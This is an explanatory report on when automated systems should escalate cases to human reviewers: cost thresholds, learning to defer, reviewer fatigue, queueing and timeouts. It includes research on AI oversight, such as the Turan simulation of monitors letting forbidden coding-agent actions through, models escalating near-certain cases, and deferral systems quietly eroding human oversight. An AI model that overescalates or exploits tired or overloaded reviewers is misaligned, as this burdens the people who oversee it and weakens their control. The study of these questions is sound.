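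Under Green's alternative, before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the task at all and present evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The agency could not justify using an unfit risk score by adding a reviewer.

Defenders of human review can reply that these duties make institutions accountable. The Uber drivers had a case because the law entitled them to more than a symbolic review, and Uber then had to explain what its employees had done. Without that duty, Uber could have openly relied on its software, and the drivers would have had less to challenge. Colorado's presumption also answers part of Green's objection, since an institution can no longer avoid the law just by saying that a person made the final decision.

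But the evidence Colorado asks for shows whether a reviewer could examine a case properly, not whether reviews catch errors. A university could prove that its reviewers had time, training and authority even if they missed nine out of ten mistakes. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works is therefore stricter than any of the five tests, and an institution can adopt it before any law requires it.

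An institution's accountability under these duties also depends on who can enforce them. The Uber drivers took the company to court themselves. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the right to human review, usually after giving the institution 60 days to correct the violation. An applicant whose reviewer merely repeated the software's decision can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under the new law.

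## Setting the thresholds from costs

Where the law leaves the choice open, an institution can send a case to a reviewer whenever the review costs less than the errors it is likely to prevent. The idea comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for a machine that may decline to classify an input, which is to decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version for yes-or-no questions. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, the machine should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answer no when it is below 0.2, and decline in between.

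Admission systems need a slightly more complicated rule, because a false admission and a false refusal are rarely equally harmful, and the reviewer can also be wrong.

### Admit, refuse or review

Let p be the probability that a case satisfies the protocol, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. The expected costs are:

- Admit: (1 − p) × the cost of a false admission
- Refuse: p × the cost of a false refusal
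- Review: a fixed amount

The system should choose the cheapest. Suppose that for the invented archive's routine papers, a false admission costs 200, a false refusal 100 and a review 10. The unit does not matter, because only the ratios affect the result. Admitting is cheaper than reviewing if

200(1 − p) < 10, so 1 − p < 0.05 and p > 0.95.

Refusing is cheaper than reviewing if

100p < 10, so p < 0.10.

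The software should therefore admit papers above 0.95, refuse those below 0.10 and send the rest to a reviewer. The range from 0.10 to 0.95 is the review band.

| Probability that the paper satisfies the protocol | Cost of admitting | Cost of refusing | Cost of reviewing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 6 | 97 | 10 | Admit |
| 0.80 | 40 | 80 | 10 | Review |
| 0.05 | 190 | 5 | 10 | Refuse |

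The software has to use the probability that a paper meets the whole protocol. If a paper has a 99% chance of meeting each of the five requirements, and the chances are independent, it has a 95.1% chance of meeting all five, and the software admits it. If the chance is 98% for each requirement, the chance of meeting all five is 90.4%, and the paper goes to a reviewer.

The archive should test the software's calibration most carefully around the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.95, where a small error can change the decision. The archive admits a paper whether its probability is 0.96 or 0.99, so mistaking one for the other has no effect.

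### When a false admission costs 5,000

Now suppose that a false admission of a high-consequence paper costs 5,000 and a review still costs 10. Admitting without review is cheaper only if

5,000(1 − p) < 10, so p > 0.998.

The software can then be wrong about at most 2 in 1,000 of the papers it admits. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing this takes about 1,500 past cases with no errors, compared with about 60 for the routine threshold. One error would raise the number of cases needed to about 2,400. The archive receives only 100 high-consequence papers a week, so collecting 1,500 would take at least 15 weeks, and checking them would take reviewers 450 hours.

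Even 1,500 clean cases might be weaker evidence than they seem if many are related. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns against treating related documents, such as invoices from one supplier, as independent. Papers from a few large laboratories would raise the same problem.

For these reasons, the archive sends every high-consequence paper to a person, whatever its score. If a false refusal still cost 100, the formula would let software refuse papers scoring below 0.10. But wrongly refusing a true warning about a contaminated vaccine might cost 5,000, which would lower the threshold to 0.002.

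### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the paper satisfies the protocol. A review of a routine paper then costs 10 plus a fifth of the expected cost of each error:

10 + 0.2 × 200(1 − p) + 0.2 × 100p = 50 − 20p.

Admitting is cheaper than reviewing if

200(1 − p) < 50 − 20p, so 180p > 150 and p > 0.83.

Refusing is cheaper if

100p < 50 − 20p, so 120p < 50 and p < 0.42.

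The review band shrinks from 0.10–0.95 to about 0.42–0.83. A paper with a probability of 0.90 used to go to a reviewer, but the software should now admit it, because the expected cost is 20 for admission and 32 for review.

Review saves the most when admitting and refusing cost the same, which happens at p = 2/3. Either decision then has an expected cost of 66.7. If reviewers have an error rate of e, a review at this point costs 10 + e(66.7 + 66.7). This equals 66.7 when

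e = 56.7 ÷ 133.3 = 42.5%.

Above that error rate the band disappears, and reviewing a routine paper is never worth the cost. The table shows how the bands change in both tiers, with the cost of a false refusal held at 100.

| Reviewers' error rate | Review band, routine papers | Review band, high-consequence papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10–0.95 | 0.10–0.998 |
| 5% | 0.19–0.92 | 0.75–0.997 |
| 10% | 0.27–0.89 | 0.86–0.996 |
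| 20% | 0.42–0.83 | 0.94–0.993 |
| 40% | 0.64–0.69 | 0.976–0.984 |

In the high tier, poor reviewing mainly widens the range in which refusal has the lowest expected cost. Refusing a paper with a 90% chance of satisfying the protocol has an expected cost of 90. Sending it to a reviewer with a 20% error rate raises that to 128, because the reviewer would admit a fifth of the bad papers. Yet refusing all such papers would keep out nine good ones for every bad one. If two reviewers both had to approve the paper, the expected cost would fall to about 72, provided that their errors were independent. Better reviewing can therefore justify referring papers that would otherwise be refused.

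Error rates of this size occur in skilled work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists' recall, the share of true cases they detect, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous mammogram readings.

A reviewer's two error rates may also differ. A reviewer who approves everything never refuses a good paper but admits every bad one. Sending a paper to this reviewer costs 10 more than admitting it automatically, whatever the probability that the paper is bad.

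Lonkar derives a similar rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. Review pays if

q < 1 − r − c/L,

where q is the chance that the software is right, r is the chance that the figure is still wrong after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. With r at 0.2, c at 10 and L at 200, review pays only below 0.75. This is lower than the archive's 0.83 because every error left after review costs 200 in Lonkar's rule, whereas the archive's reviewers also make false refusals, which cost 100.

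Reviewers are more likely to be able to correct some kinds of error than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a case's priority should depend on the problem's likelihood and impact, the cost of review, and whether someone can fix the problem. A reviewer at the archive can compare a paper's tables with its data files, but probably can't tell whether a laboratory invented the measurements. Sending that reviewer more papers because fraud is likely would achieve little.

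### Putting the rule into software

Overconfidence effectively lowers the threshold. If the software states 95% for routine papers that really have a 90% chance of satisfying the protocol, each admission has an expected cost of 20 instead of 10. In the high tier, overstating the probability by only half a percentage point matters more. If the software states 99.8% for a paper that really has a 99.3% chance, admitting it has an expected cost of 35.

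An institution should not let a language model choose the threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act on it or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from about 53% to a theoretical value above 100%, which means that some models tended to escalate even near-certain predictions. Larger models were not consistently more cautious.

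Two models then had to decide whether to escalate when an error cost four times as much as escalating, so escalation was correct whenever accuracy was below 75%. The models made the right choice 62% and 65% of the time without being told the costs, and 79% and 87% of the time when given the costs and more reasoning. Training one of them on worked calculations raised its score to almost 100%, but the prompt supplied the accuracy, so the model only had to do arithmetic that ordinary code can do.

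If the probabilities are unreliable, an institution can choose the thresholds directly from past results. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, finds the two cut-off scores that give the best total of costs and benefits on labelled cases. In a test on diabetes diagnosis with seven sets of costs, declining to decide was worthwhile in only three. In the other four, the cost of errors was too low relative to the benefit of a right answer, which the method counts as lost when the machine declines. When the two types of error cost 4 and 8 times as much as declining, the machine declined on scores from 0.20 to 0.25. When both error costs were quadrupled, this band widened to 0.10 to 0.90. The test used only about 150 patients to both set and check the cut-offs, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the band clearly depends on the costs.

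### What the formula leaves out

Nobody can say exactly what a patient's death costs an archive, but the archive often needs to know only whether the cost is above a certain level. If a drug paper has a 1% chance of failing the protocol, a perfect review that costs 10 is worthwhile as long as a false admission costs more than 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000, or 100 times the cost of the review. People who put the cost of a false admission at 5,000 and people who put it at 5 million can therefore agree to review the paper.

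*The More the Better?* (2026) uses such a break-even ratio to compare one AI agent with a team of them at finding defects in financial memos. The team caught more defects on most models but raised more false alarms. When 2% of the items were defective, the estimated break-even ratio for one model was between 10 and 134, meaning that a missed defect had to cost at least that many times as much as a false alarm for the team to be worth using. A range that wide may not settle whether to use the team.

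Some results depend heavily on the assumed penalties for errors. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a language model that scored the risk of 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard. With the penalty for allowing a forbidden action set at 50 times the penalty for escalating a safe one, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. Turan acknowledges that a smaller ratio would change this, so an institution should repeat its calculation with several plausible penalties, chosen before it sees which ones give a convenient workload.

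The formula includes only the costs entered into it. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict when a language model would misjudge online content. They based the cost of an error on the revenue lost when customers left, which made a review cost about 64% as much as an error. Under the rule above, a perfect review would be worthwhile only if the model's verdict was more than 64% likely to be wrong. Their estimate left out the harm that hateful or violent posts do to people. If including that harm made an error ten times as costly, the threshold would fall to 6.4%.

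The archive can leave out applicants' losses in the same way. If it counts only its own loss from a false refusal, say 20, its software should refuse any paper below 0.50. If it also counts the job an author might lose, and puts the total at 500, the threshold falls to 0.02. An applicant's loss is therefore a good reason not to let software refuse the paper.

Some duties should be fixed rules rather than costs. If the law lets only a person refuse a traveller, the software has no refusal threshold, however low the probability. Assigning a very high cost to breaching the duty would not have the same effect, because a sufficiently extreme probability could still outweigh it. The system should apply such duties first and compare costs only among the options that remain.

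The formula also treats each case separately, whereas one agent's unreviewed error may lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm per action rise with the share of actions left unreviewed. In its example, the harm from one isolated action is a third of the cost of a review, so under the simple rule no actions would be reviewed. When the model includes the spread of errors, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. That share depends on an assumed rate of spread, which an institution would have to estimate from its own incidents.

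### The value of a review for later cases

A review also shows whether the software was right, which can improve later decisions. Suppose the archive starts to receive 50 papers a week of a new type and estimates from a few early cases that each has a 96% chance of satisfying the protocol. Admitting one has an expected cost of 8, so the software admits them all under the rule. If the true chance is only 90%, the expected cost is 20 each, and the archive loses 500 a week more than if it had reviewed them. It may never discover this, because it no longer reviews any of these papers. Reviewing five a week would gradually expose such a mistake, and would cost only 10 a week more than admitting them if the estimate is right.

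*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious estimate of the software's accuracy. The estimate starts at zero, which favours review, and rises towards the observed accuracy as reviewers complete more cases. Three correct answers in a row are therefore not enough to end reviews of that kind of case. The method assumes that reviewers are always right, so it would also learn their mistakes.

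Content-moderation systems commonly use two fixed thresholds, much like the archive's. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, object that fixed thresholds ignore what the software could learn from a review. They add a separate queue for posts whose labels would improve later decisions, and let only one such post wait at a time so that learning does not use up the reviewers' time. They also note that two types of post can look equally harmful on average even though harm varies much more from post to post in one type. A reviewer is more useful for that type because the average reveals little about any single post.

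### When a fixed rule is better

A fixed rule, such as "always review a paper that recommends a dose", sends a case to a person because of some fact about the case. Such a rule can be wasteful because it ignores the software's probability. Suppose the archive always reviewed papers with an unusual file format, and 30 arrived each week, each with a 99% chance of satisfying the protocol. Admitting one would have an expected cost of 2, so reviewing all 30 would waste 240 and take nine hours each week. The rule would also keep sending these papers to reviewers after the software had learned to read the format.

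In the high tier, a fixed rule works more like insurance. Reviewing all 100 papers costs 1,000 a week. If each paper had a 99.9% chance of satisfying the protocol, admitting them automatically would have an expected cost of 500, so the reviews would waste 500. If the chance were 98%, the expected cost would be 10,000. The archive cannot yet tell which figure is right, and the possible waste is small compared with the possible loss.

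Fixed rules are also better for unfamiliar cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats these separately from ambiguous ones. The software's estimate of its own chance of error may be wrong on a new kind of case, so putting that estimate into a cost formula gives a precise but poorly supported answer.

Cost-based thresholds work best when there are many similar cases, people can later establish which decisions were wrong, and a single error does limited harm. A fixed rule is preferable if the law requires human review, the error rate is too low to verify, or the case is new to the software. Fixed rules are also easier to audit and to explain to applicants. Most institutions will need both, as the archive does.

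### Learning to defer

The calculations so far used the same error rate for every reviewer and every case. In a method called learning to defer, a system is trained on past cases to predict when a person would do better than the software. Suppose the archive's software correctly decides 90% of both drug trials and computer-checked proofs. If a reviewer correctly decides 97% of the trials but only 80% of the proofs, the system should send the reviewer the trials and decide the proofs itself, whereas a single confidence threshold would treat both groups alike.

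The system has two parts. A classifier predicts the answer, and a second part, called the rejector, decides whether to use that answer or ask the person. Training requires past cases with the correct answer and the person's answer. In the standard version, the best rule is to defer if

P(the person is right) ≥ P(the software's best answer is right).

This rule treats all errors as equally serious and review as free. An admission system would instead compare expected costs, using the reviewer's predicted error rates for the case rather than the flat 20%.

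Reviewers' accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Its authors built a system that decides when to defer to a person based partly on how far into the session the person is and whether their recent answers were right.

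They tested it on labelling photographs, using the accuracy patterns of three real annotators to simulate the person. It raised the combined accuracy of person and software by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although with 200 answers per annotator the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning when the person's accuracy usually dropped. Withholding feedback on the person's recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

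On chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues' method raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.837. But they simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain for a real radiologist would probably be smaller.

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compared ways of choosing which patients clinicians should review first when correcting a language model's reading of cancer treatment histories. When a calibrated measure of the evidence set the order, the share of errors fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed 45% of the patients. Reaching the same level required reviewing 62% when clinicians started with the patients on whom the model stated the lowest confidence, and 82% when patients were chosen at random. The study covered only 136 patients, but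 the difference is large enough to make it worth testing which signal to use.

The archive would struggle to train such a system. Mou and colleagues trained theirs on about 45,000 photographs, each with a simulated answer from the person. The archive's reviewers together complete at most 200 cases a week, or about 3,500 a year each. Someone else would also have to establish the correct verdicts, because if the reviewer's own answers were treated as correct, the reviewer's measured error rate would be zero. A simpler start would be to measure each reviewer's error rate on a few broad types of paper and calculate a separate review band for each.

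Learning to defer can also reduce human oversight without anyone deciding to reduce it. As a reviewer tires, the software takes over more cases, including ones it may get wrong. If it then rarely defers, it gets little evidence that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to find out, and letting people override the software. They also warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor reviewers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) adds the risks of unequal error rates between groups and of unclear responsibility when a person and a model share a decision. An institution that uses the method should therefore measure errors separately for each group of applicants, and should not let the rejector decide who handles cases that require a person.

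## Keeping escalated cases within reviewers' capacity

So far every review has carried the same penalty of 10, which is realistic only while reviewers have time to spare. Each week the hypothetical archive sends them 80 unclear routine papers and 100 high-consequence ones. That makes 180 reviews, which is within their weekly capacity of 200.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long those papers will wait. Its simplest model treats the three reviewers as one server that completes 200 cases a week. The mean time from a paper's arrival to its decision is then

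1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

| Papers per week | Mean time to a decision | In reviewers' working time |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.05 weeks | 1 hour |
| 190 | 0.1 weeks | 2 hours |
| 195 | 0.2 weeks | 4 hours, or one working day |
| 199 | 1 week | 20 hours |
| 200 or more | The backlog grows without limit | – |

Fifteen extra papers a week, an 8% increase, quadruple the mean time because papers arrive unevenly and reviewers cannot save an idle hour on Monday for a busy Thursday. For the same reason, the backlog grows even when exactly 200 arrive each week.

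The formula assumes that papers arrive independently at a steady average rate, that reviewers take them in order and that nobody withdraws. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The formula treats the three reviewers as one, but this makes little difference, since modelling them separately gives 0.056 weeks at 180 papers.

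The spread of review times matters more. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the mean wait before a review begins:

ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × mean review time.

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. If every review took equally long, the mean time to a decision at 180 papers a week would fall from 0.05 weeks to about 0.03. If the standard deviation were twice the mean, the mean time to a decision would rise to about 0.12 weeks. A few papers that take hours to review can therefore delay all the others, so the archive might put the slow papers in a separate queue.

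Bartolucci and Vivo also count work that comes back because a reviewer missed an error. If one review in ten led to another, the archive's 180 new papers would require 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200 reviews, leaving no spare capacity.

Even with many reviewers, the time to a decision can rise steeply as they near full capacity. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, simulated moving one queue of Facebook posts to a review centre in Texas. The simulated move raised the share of reviewers' time in use from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. They used a simulator because Facebook's arrivals and staffing vary too much for standard formulas. It replays past cases with reviewers' actual working hours and skills, and the archive could do the same with last year's submissions.

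Such a replay would also show how long a backlog from one busy week lasts. If 300 papers need review in a week and reviewers can handle 200, 100 are left over. If reviewers then have time for only 20 extra papers a week, clearing the backlog takes another five weeks.

### Letting the thresholds respond to the queue

A review uses a reviewer's time and also delays every case behind it. In the simple model, one more paper adds a total waiting time of

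capacity ÷ (capacity − arrivals)²,

which is half a week at 180 papers and 8 weeks at 195. Suppose a week of waiting costs 2 per paper. A review then really costs 11 at the lower load and 26 at the higher one. For routine papers and perfect reviewers, the review band shrinks from 0.11–0.945 to 0.26–0.87. In the high tier, the threshold for admission falls only from 0.998 to 0.995, so nearly all the relief has to come from routine papers.

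Saketos and colleagues derive the best policy for when a language model should refer questions to experts with a limited queue. The system should refer a question if the expected harm from a wrong answer outweighs the burden of the review plus the congestion it adds. The threshold therefore depends on the current backlog, and referral is impossible when the queue is full. In a test on 50,000 medical exam questions, accounting for the queue was essential when experts could not clear each referral before the next question arrived, but gave no benefit when they could.

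If thresholds move with the load, two identical papers may get different treatment because one arrived in a busy week. Bartolucci and Vivo show that overloaded reviewers act rationally when they check fewer drafts and spend less time on each one, which weakens scrutiny when a mistake is most likely to slip through. People can also deliberately overload the archive to get a case past tired reviewers. The archive should therefore set a minimum width for the band in advance, exempt the high tier from narrowing, and record which thresholds applied to each paper.

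### Balancing errors, delay and learning

Lykouris and Weng developed a fuller model for content moderation in 2024 and have since revised it. Software sorts each new post into a type and knows, or gradually learns, how harm varies within that type. Only a reviewer can see how harmful the particular post is. The system then makes three decisions:

1. Whether to keep or remove the post for now, whichever has the lower expected loss.
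2. Whether to send it to the review queue.
3. Which waiting post a free reviewer should take next.

The system makes the second decision by comparing the loss a review could avoid with the congestion it would add. Lykouris and Weng measure congestion by the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Suppose 80% of the posts of some type are harmless and removing one causes a loss of 1 an hour, while the other 20% each cause a loss of 3 an hour if they stay up. The average loss is 0.6 an hour from keeping a post and 0.8 from removing it, so the system keeps it. If posts stay on view for 10 hours, the expected loss without a review is 6. If loss and congestion have equal weight, the system sends this post for review only while fewer than six others are waiting. Reviewers then take a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long its reviews take.

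When the harmfulness of a type of post is still uncertain, the system starts from estimates that favour review and also uses the separate queue for informative posts. Learning is slow when reviewers are busy, because the system receives a reviewer's decision only after the post has waited in the queue.

Lykouris and Weng compare each policy with an ideal one that has the same staff. If software or people alone decide every case, the shortfall can grow in proportion to how long posts stay up. Under their rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stay up four times as long, the shortfall at most about doubles. These results assume that reviewers always see a post's true harm. The archive would also need to measure the harm of delay differently, because a post can do harm while it waits for review, whereas delaying a paper mainly harms its author.

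### Assigning cases to particular reviewers

Capacity also depends on which reviewer gets which paper. Suppose one reviewer is right on 95% of drug trials and 90% of surveys, and a colleague is right on 90% of trials and 70% of surveys. Each has time for one more paper, and one trial and one survey are waiting. Giving the trial to the first reviewer, who is better at trials, leaves the survey to the colleague and yields an expected 1.65 correct decisions, while the opposite assignment yields 1.80.

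*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that automates this choice. One model estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right on each case, and an optimiser then assigns a whole batch at once without exceeding any reviewer's limit. Training requires only one reviewer's verdict per case, which is what most institutions have. Because the limits are applied only during assignment, they can be adjusted when a reviewer is on holiday.

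Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF by using it to assign artificial bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, to software and nine simulated fraud analysts. It cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other ways of assigning cases. Real analysts may err in less predictable ways, and the simulation did not include fatigue.

FALCON, the method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, also accounts for reviewers' fatigue. It counts the cases a person has handled in the session and assumes that their accuracy rises briefly and then declines. The system learns when to refer cases to the person, within upper and lower limits on their share of the work. In a test on one set of photographs with a simulated person who tired quickly, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over all ways of dividing the work, was 72.4%, compared with 67.4% for the best alternative.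 Its lead was 0.8 percentage points when the simulated person stayed accurate.

FALCON also outperformed the other methods when its simulated person followed a decline in performance measured in radiologists. But it assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session. When the person is very tired, it lets software decide even hard cases. That may be acceptable for a routine paper, but a high-consequence paper should wait until the reviewer has rested.

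### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can let more harmful ones through. Turan simulated this with the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier. Turan had labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 forbidden. Any action with a risk score at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

The reviewer was always right for the first 10, 25 or 50 reviews, depending on the run. Reliability then fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability reached 20% by the 65th review. The table shows how many of the 83 actions that were not safe got through.

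| Reviews before reliability falls | Escalation rate with the least harm | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three runs, because reviewing safe actions used up attention needed later for dangerous ones. But the decline in reliability was assumed, not measured, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. No human reviewers took part. The three raters were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, and their moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52) showed how contestable the labels were.

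The range of 64–72% depends on the assumed decline in reviewers' attention, a set of mostly difficult actions and a weak risk score, so it is not a target for other institutions. The simulation also had no breaks or changes of shift. If a fresh reviewer took over after every 25 cases, escalating everything would catch every dangerous action in this model. Establishing how far real reviewers' attention declines requires evidence from people.

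### Overload in conference peer review

At machine-learning conferences, submissions have outgrown the supply of qualified reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei report in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) that the total for 2026 was 30,709, and they expected the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) to receive more than 60,000 submissions. At three reviews per paper and two hours per review, the 2026 NeurIPS papers needed about 184,000 hours of reviewing, three quarters of which went to papers the conference rejected.

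Conferences have recruited huge numbers of reviewers. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, slightly more than one per paper. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that early-career researchers do much of this work, nearly always unpaid. Conferences can therefore recruit enough reviewers to match their submissions and still have too little expertise.

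Some venues tie the supply of reviews to the number of papers. ICML, another machine-learning conference, requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and may reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglects their reviewing. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* asks for four reviews from the volunteer nominated for each submission, up to 16 per person. This approach fails when no author is qualified to review, as with about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions.

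For 2027, ICLR limited every author to 20 papers and allowed new authors only one paper with no author qualified to review. The organisers noted that papers without a qualified author were accepted about half as often as others, even after initial screening, although some were excellent. They also conceded that the rule could hurt established researchers from other fields and encourage people to add a qualified colleague as an author who had contributed nothing.

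Arbuzov and colleagues simulated limits on submissions in a model fitted to two NeurIPS experiments, in which a second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. In the simulation, ICLR's rule for new authors saved only about 4% of reviewing hours. Authors who had just entered the field led 76% of the papers the rule blocked, though they made up about 29% of all authors. A stricter limit of two papers per lead author saved 24% of reviewing hours but kept out about 6% of the best papers.

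They propose changing how conferences review papers instead. For every 1,000 submissions:

1. An optional AI check turns back 200 that are badly written or contain basic errors.
2. Authors of other submissions rank short summaries of the remaining 800, which takes 1,600 hours.
3. The top 300 get three full reviews each, which takes 1,800 hours.

The total is 3,400 hours instead of 6,000, not counting the half hour authors would spend correcting each summary. In the simulation, the conference accepted 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% now. This assumes that a ranking based on a summary is as reliable as one full review, which nobody has measured. Papers cut before the last stage would get no written review.

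An archive can copy the short first look but not the ranking, because it should admit every paper that satisfies the protocol. If a reviewer spends 6 minutes on each unclear routine paper and 18 more on each one still unresolved, the first look must settle more than a third of the papers to save time. If it settles half, the 80 papers take 20 hours instead of the 24 they would take at 18 minutes each.

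### Choices when the queue is full

An institution whose reviewers cannot keep up has five main choices, and each puts the cost on different people.

| Choice | Effect at the archive | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the review band | Software decides more routine papers | Readers of bad papers and authors of wrongly refused ones |
| Add reviewers | A fourth raises capacity to about 267 a week | The archive, or volunteers if it does not pay them |
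| Slow intake | Fewer papers arrive each week | Authors, including careful ones |
| Admit provisionally | Review follows publication | Readers who rely on the paper before its review |
| Refuse by default | Papers leave the queue without a review | Authors whose papers satisfy the protocol |

Narrowing the band does the least harm if the archive drops the least useful reviews rather than choosing at random. With perfect reviewers, reviewing a routine paper that has a 93% chance of satisfying the protocol reduces the expected loss by 4, whereas reviewing one with a 67% chance reduces it by about 57.

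Adding reviewers works quickly. A fourth reviewer would cut the mean time to a decision at 195 papers a week from 0.2 weeks to about 0.014. But Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that extra capacity only postpones overload if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year. At 30% annual growth, doubling capacity postpones it by 2.6 years. At that rate, the archive's workload would rise from 180 reviews a week to more than 200 in about five months. Growth may not stay that high, and Naito's model is not fitted to any real institution, but planning for a single year's volume would be unwise. Volume can also jump suddenly, as when Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before.

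Naito prefers to limit how much work enters review each period, measured by countable features such as pages and citations. Submissions beyond the limit would wait. This avoids judging their content, but trivial papers could delay an urgent warning. Some institutions limit individuals instead. In 2026 arXiv restricted each submitter to two papers a month. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that this cap has sharpened the debate over how to protect the literature. A limit per person slows prolific submitters, but total submissions can still rise if more people submit.

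For AI agents, slowing intake means letting them attempt less. One risk of using many agents together is that oversight saturates before people can intervene (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a flood of escalations trigger either tighter limits on what an agent may do or a requirement for a second approver. Tighter limits reduce reviewers' workload, but a second approver adds to it.

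Provisional admission does not reduce the number of reviews either. If more papers arrive than reviewers can examine, some provisional admissions will become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. The archive should use this option only for routine papers, during a surge that it expects to end, and with a visible notice on each paper.

Refusing papers by default is safest for readers and takes the fewest resources for the archive, which is a reason for caution. It removes the backlog, so managers may not notice that they need more staff. Authors may also resubmit refused papers, which returns them to the queue.

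The archive should first narrow the routine band within its fixed limits, then slow routine intake while it recruits reviewers. High-consequence papers should still be reviewed, even if they have to wait. Reviewers can take these papers first. At 180 papers a week, this would cut the mean time to a decision to about 0.014 weeks for high-consequence papers and raise it to about 0.095 weeks for routine ones.

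### When nobody answers in time

Every escalated case needs a deadline and a set outcome if the deadline passes. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists approval processes without timeouts as a common mistake because an agent can stall indefinitely when its reviewer is away. When a request times out, AWS advises sending it to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default.

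Default outcomes may seem to matter only in rare cases, but they can become common quickly. In the archive's simple model, the share of papers still undecided after t weeks is

e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × t).

With a deadline of one working day (0.2 weeks), about 2% of papers, or three a week, miss the deadline when 180 arrive each week. When 195 arrive, 37% miss it, or about 72 a week. The default decision would then apply to more than a third of the cases the archive had considered too uncertain or too serious for software.

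When no reviewer responds in time, the system should default to the outcome that is easier to reverse, and it should never admit a high-consequence case by default. An agent's request to delete records should expire without running. A routine paper can stay on hold while it goes to a second reviewer. The warning about a contaminated vaccine has no safe default, so the archive needs someone on call who must decide.

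A missed deadline is not evidence about the merits of a case, so the archive should record the case as "expired", not "refused", tell the author that nobody examined it, and let the paper keep its place in the queue. The archive can also set an alert for when 40 papers are with reviewers or waiting for them. At 180 arrivals, the average is 9, and the number reaches 40 only about 1.5% of the time. At 195 arrivals, it is at least 40 more than a third of the time. The alert would therefore rarely be a false alarm, and staff could act on it before cases began to be decided by default.

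## Evidence that reviewers approve without checking

Reviewers who have enough time for each case may not use it. They may approve a case because software has already checked it or because the last 50 cases were fine. Turan's simulation assumed that reviewers' attention declines, but three experiments published in 2026 show what real people did when they should have rejected what they were shown.

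### One dangerous command among routine prompts

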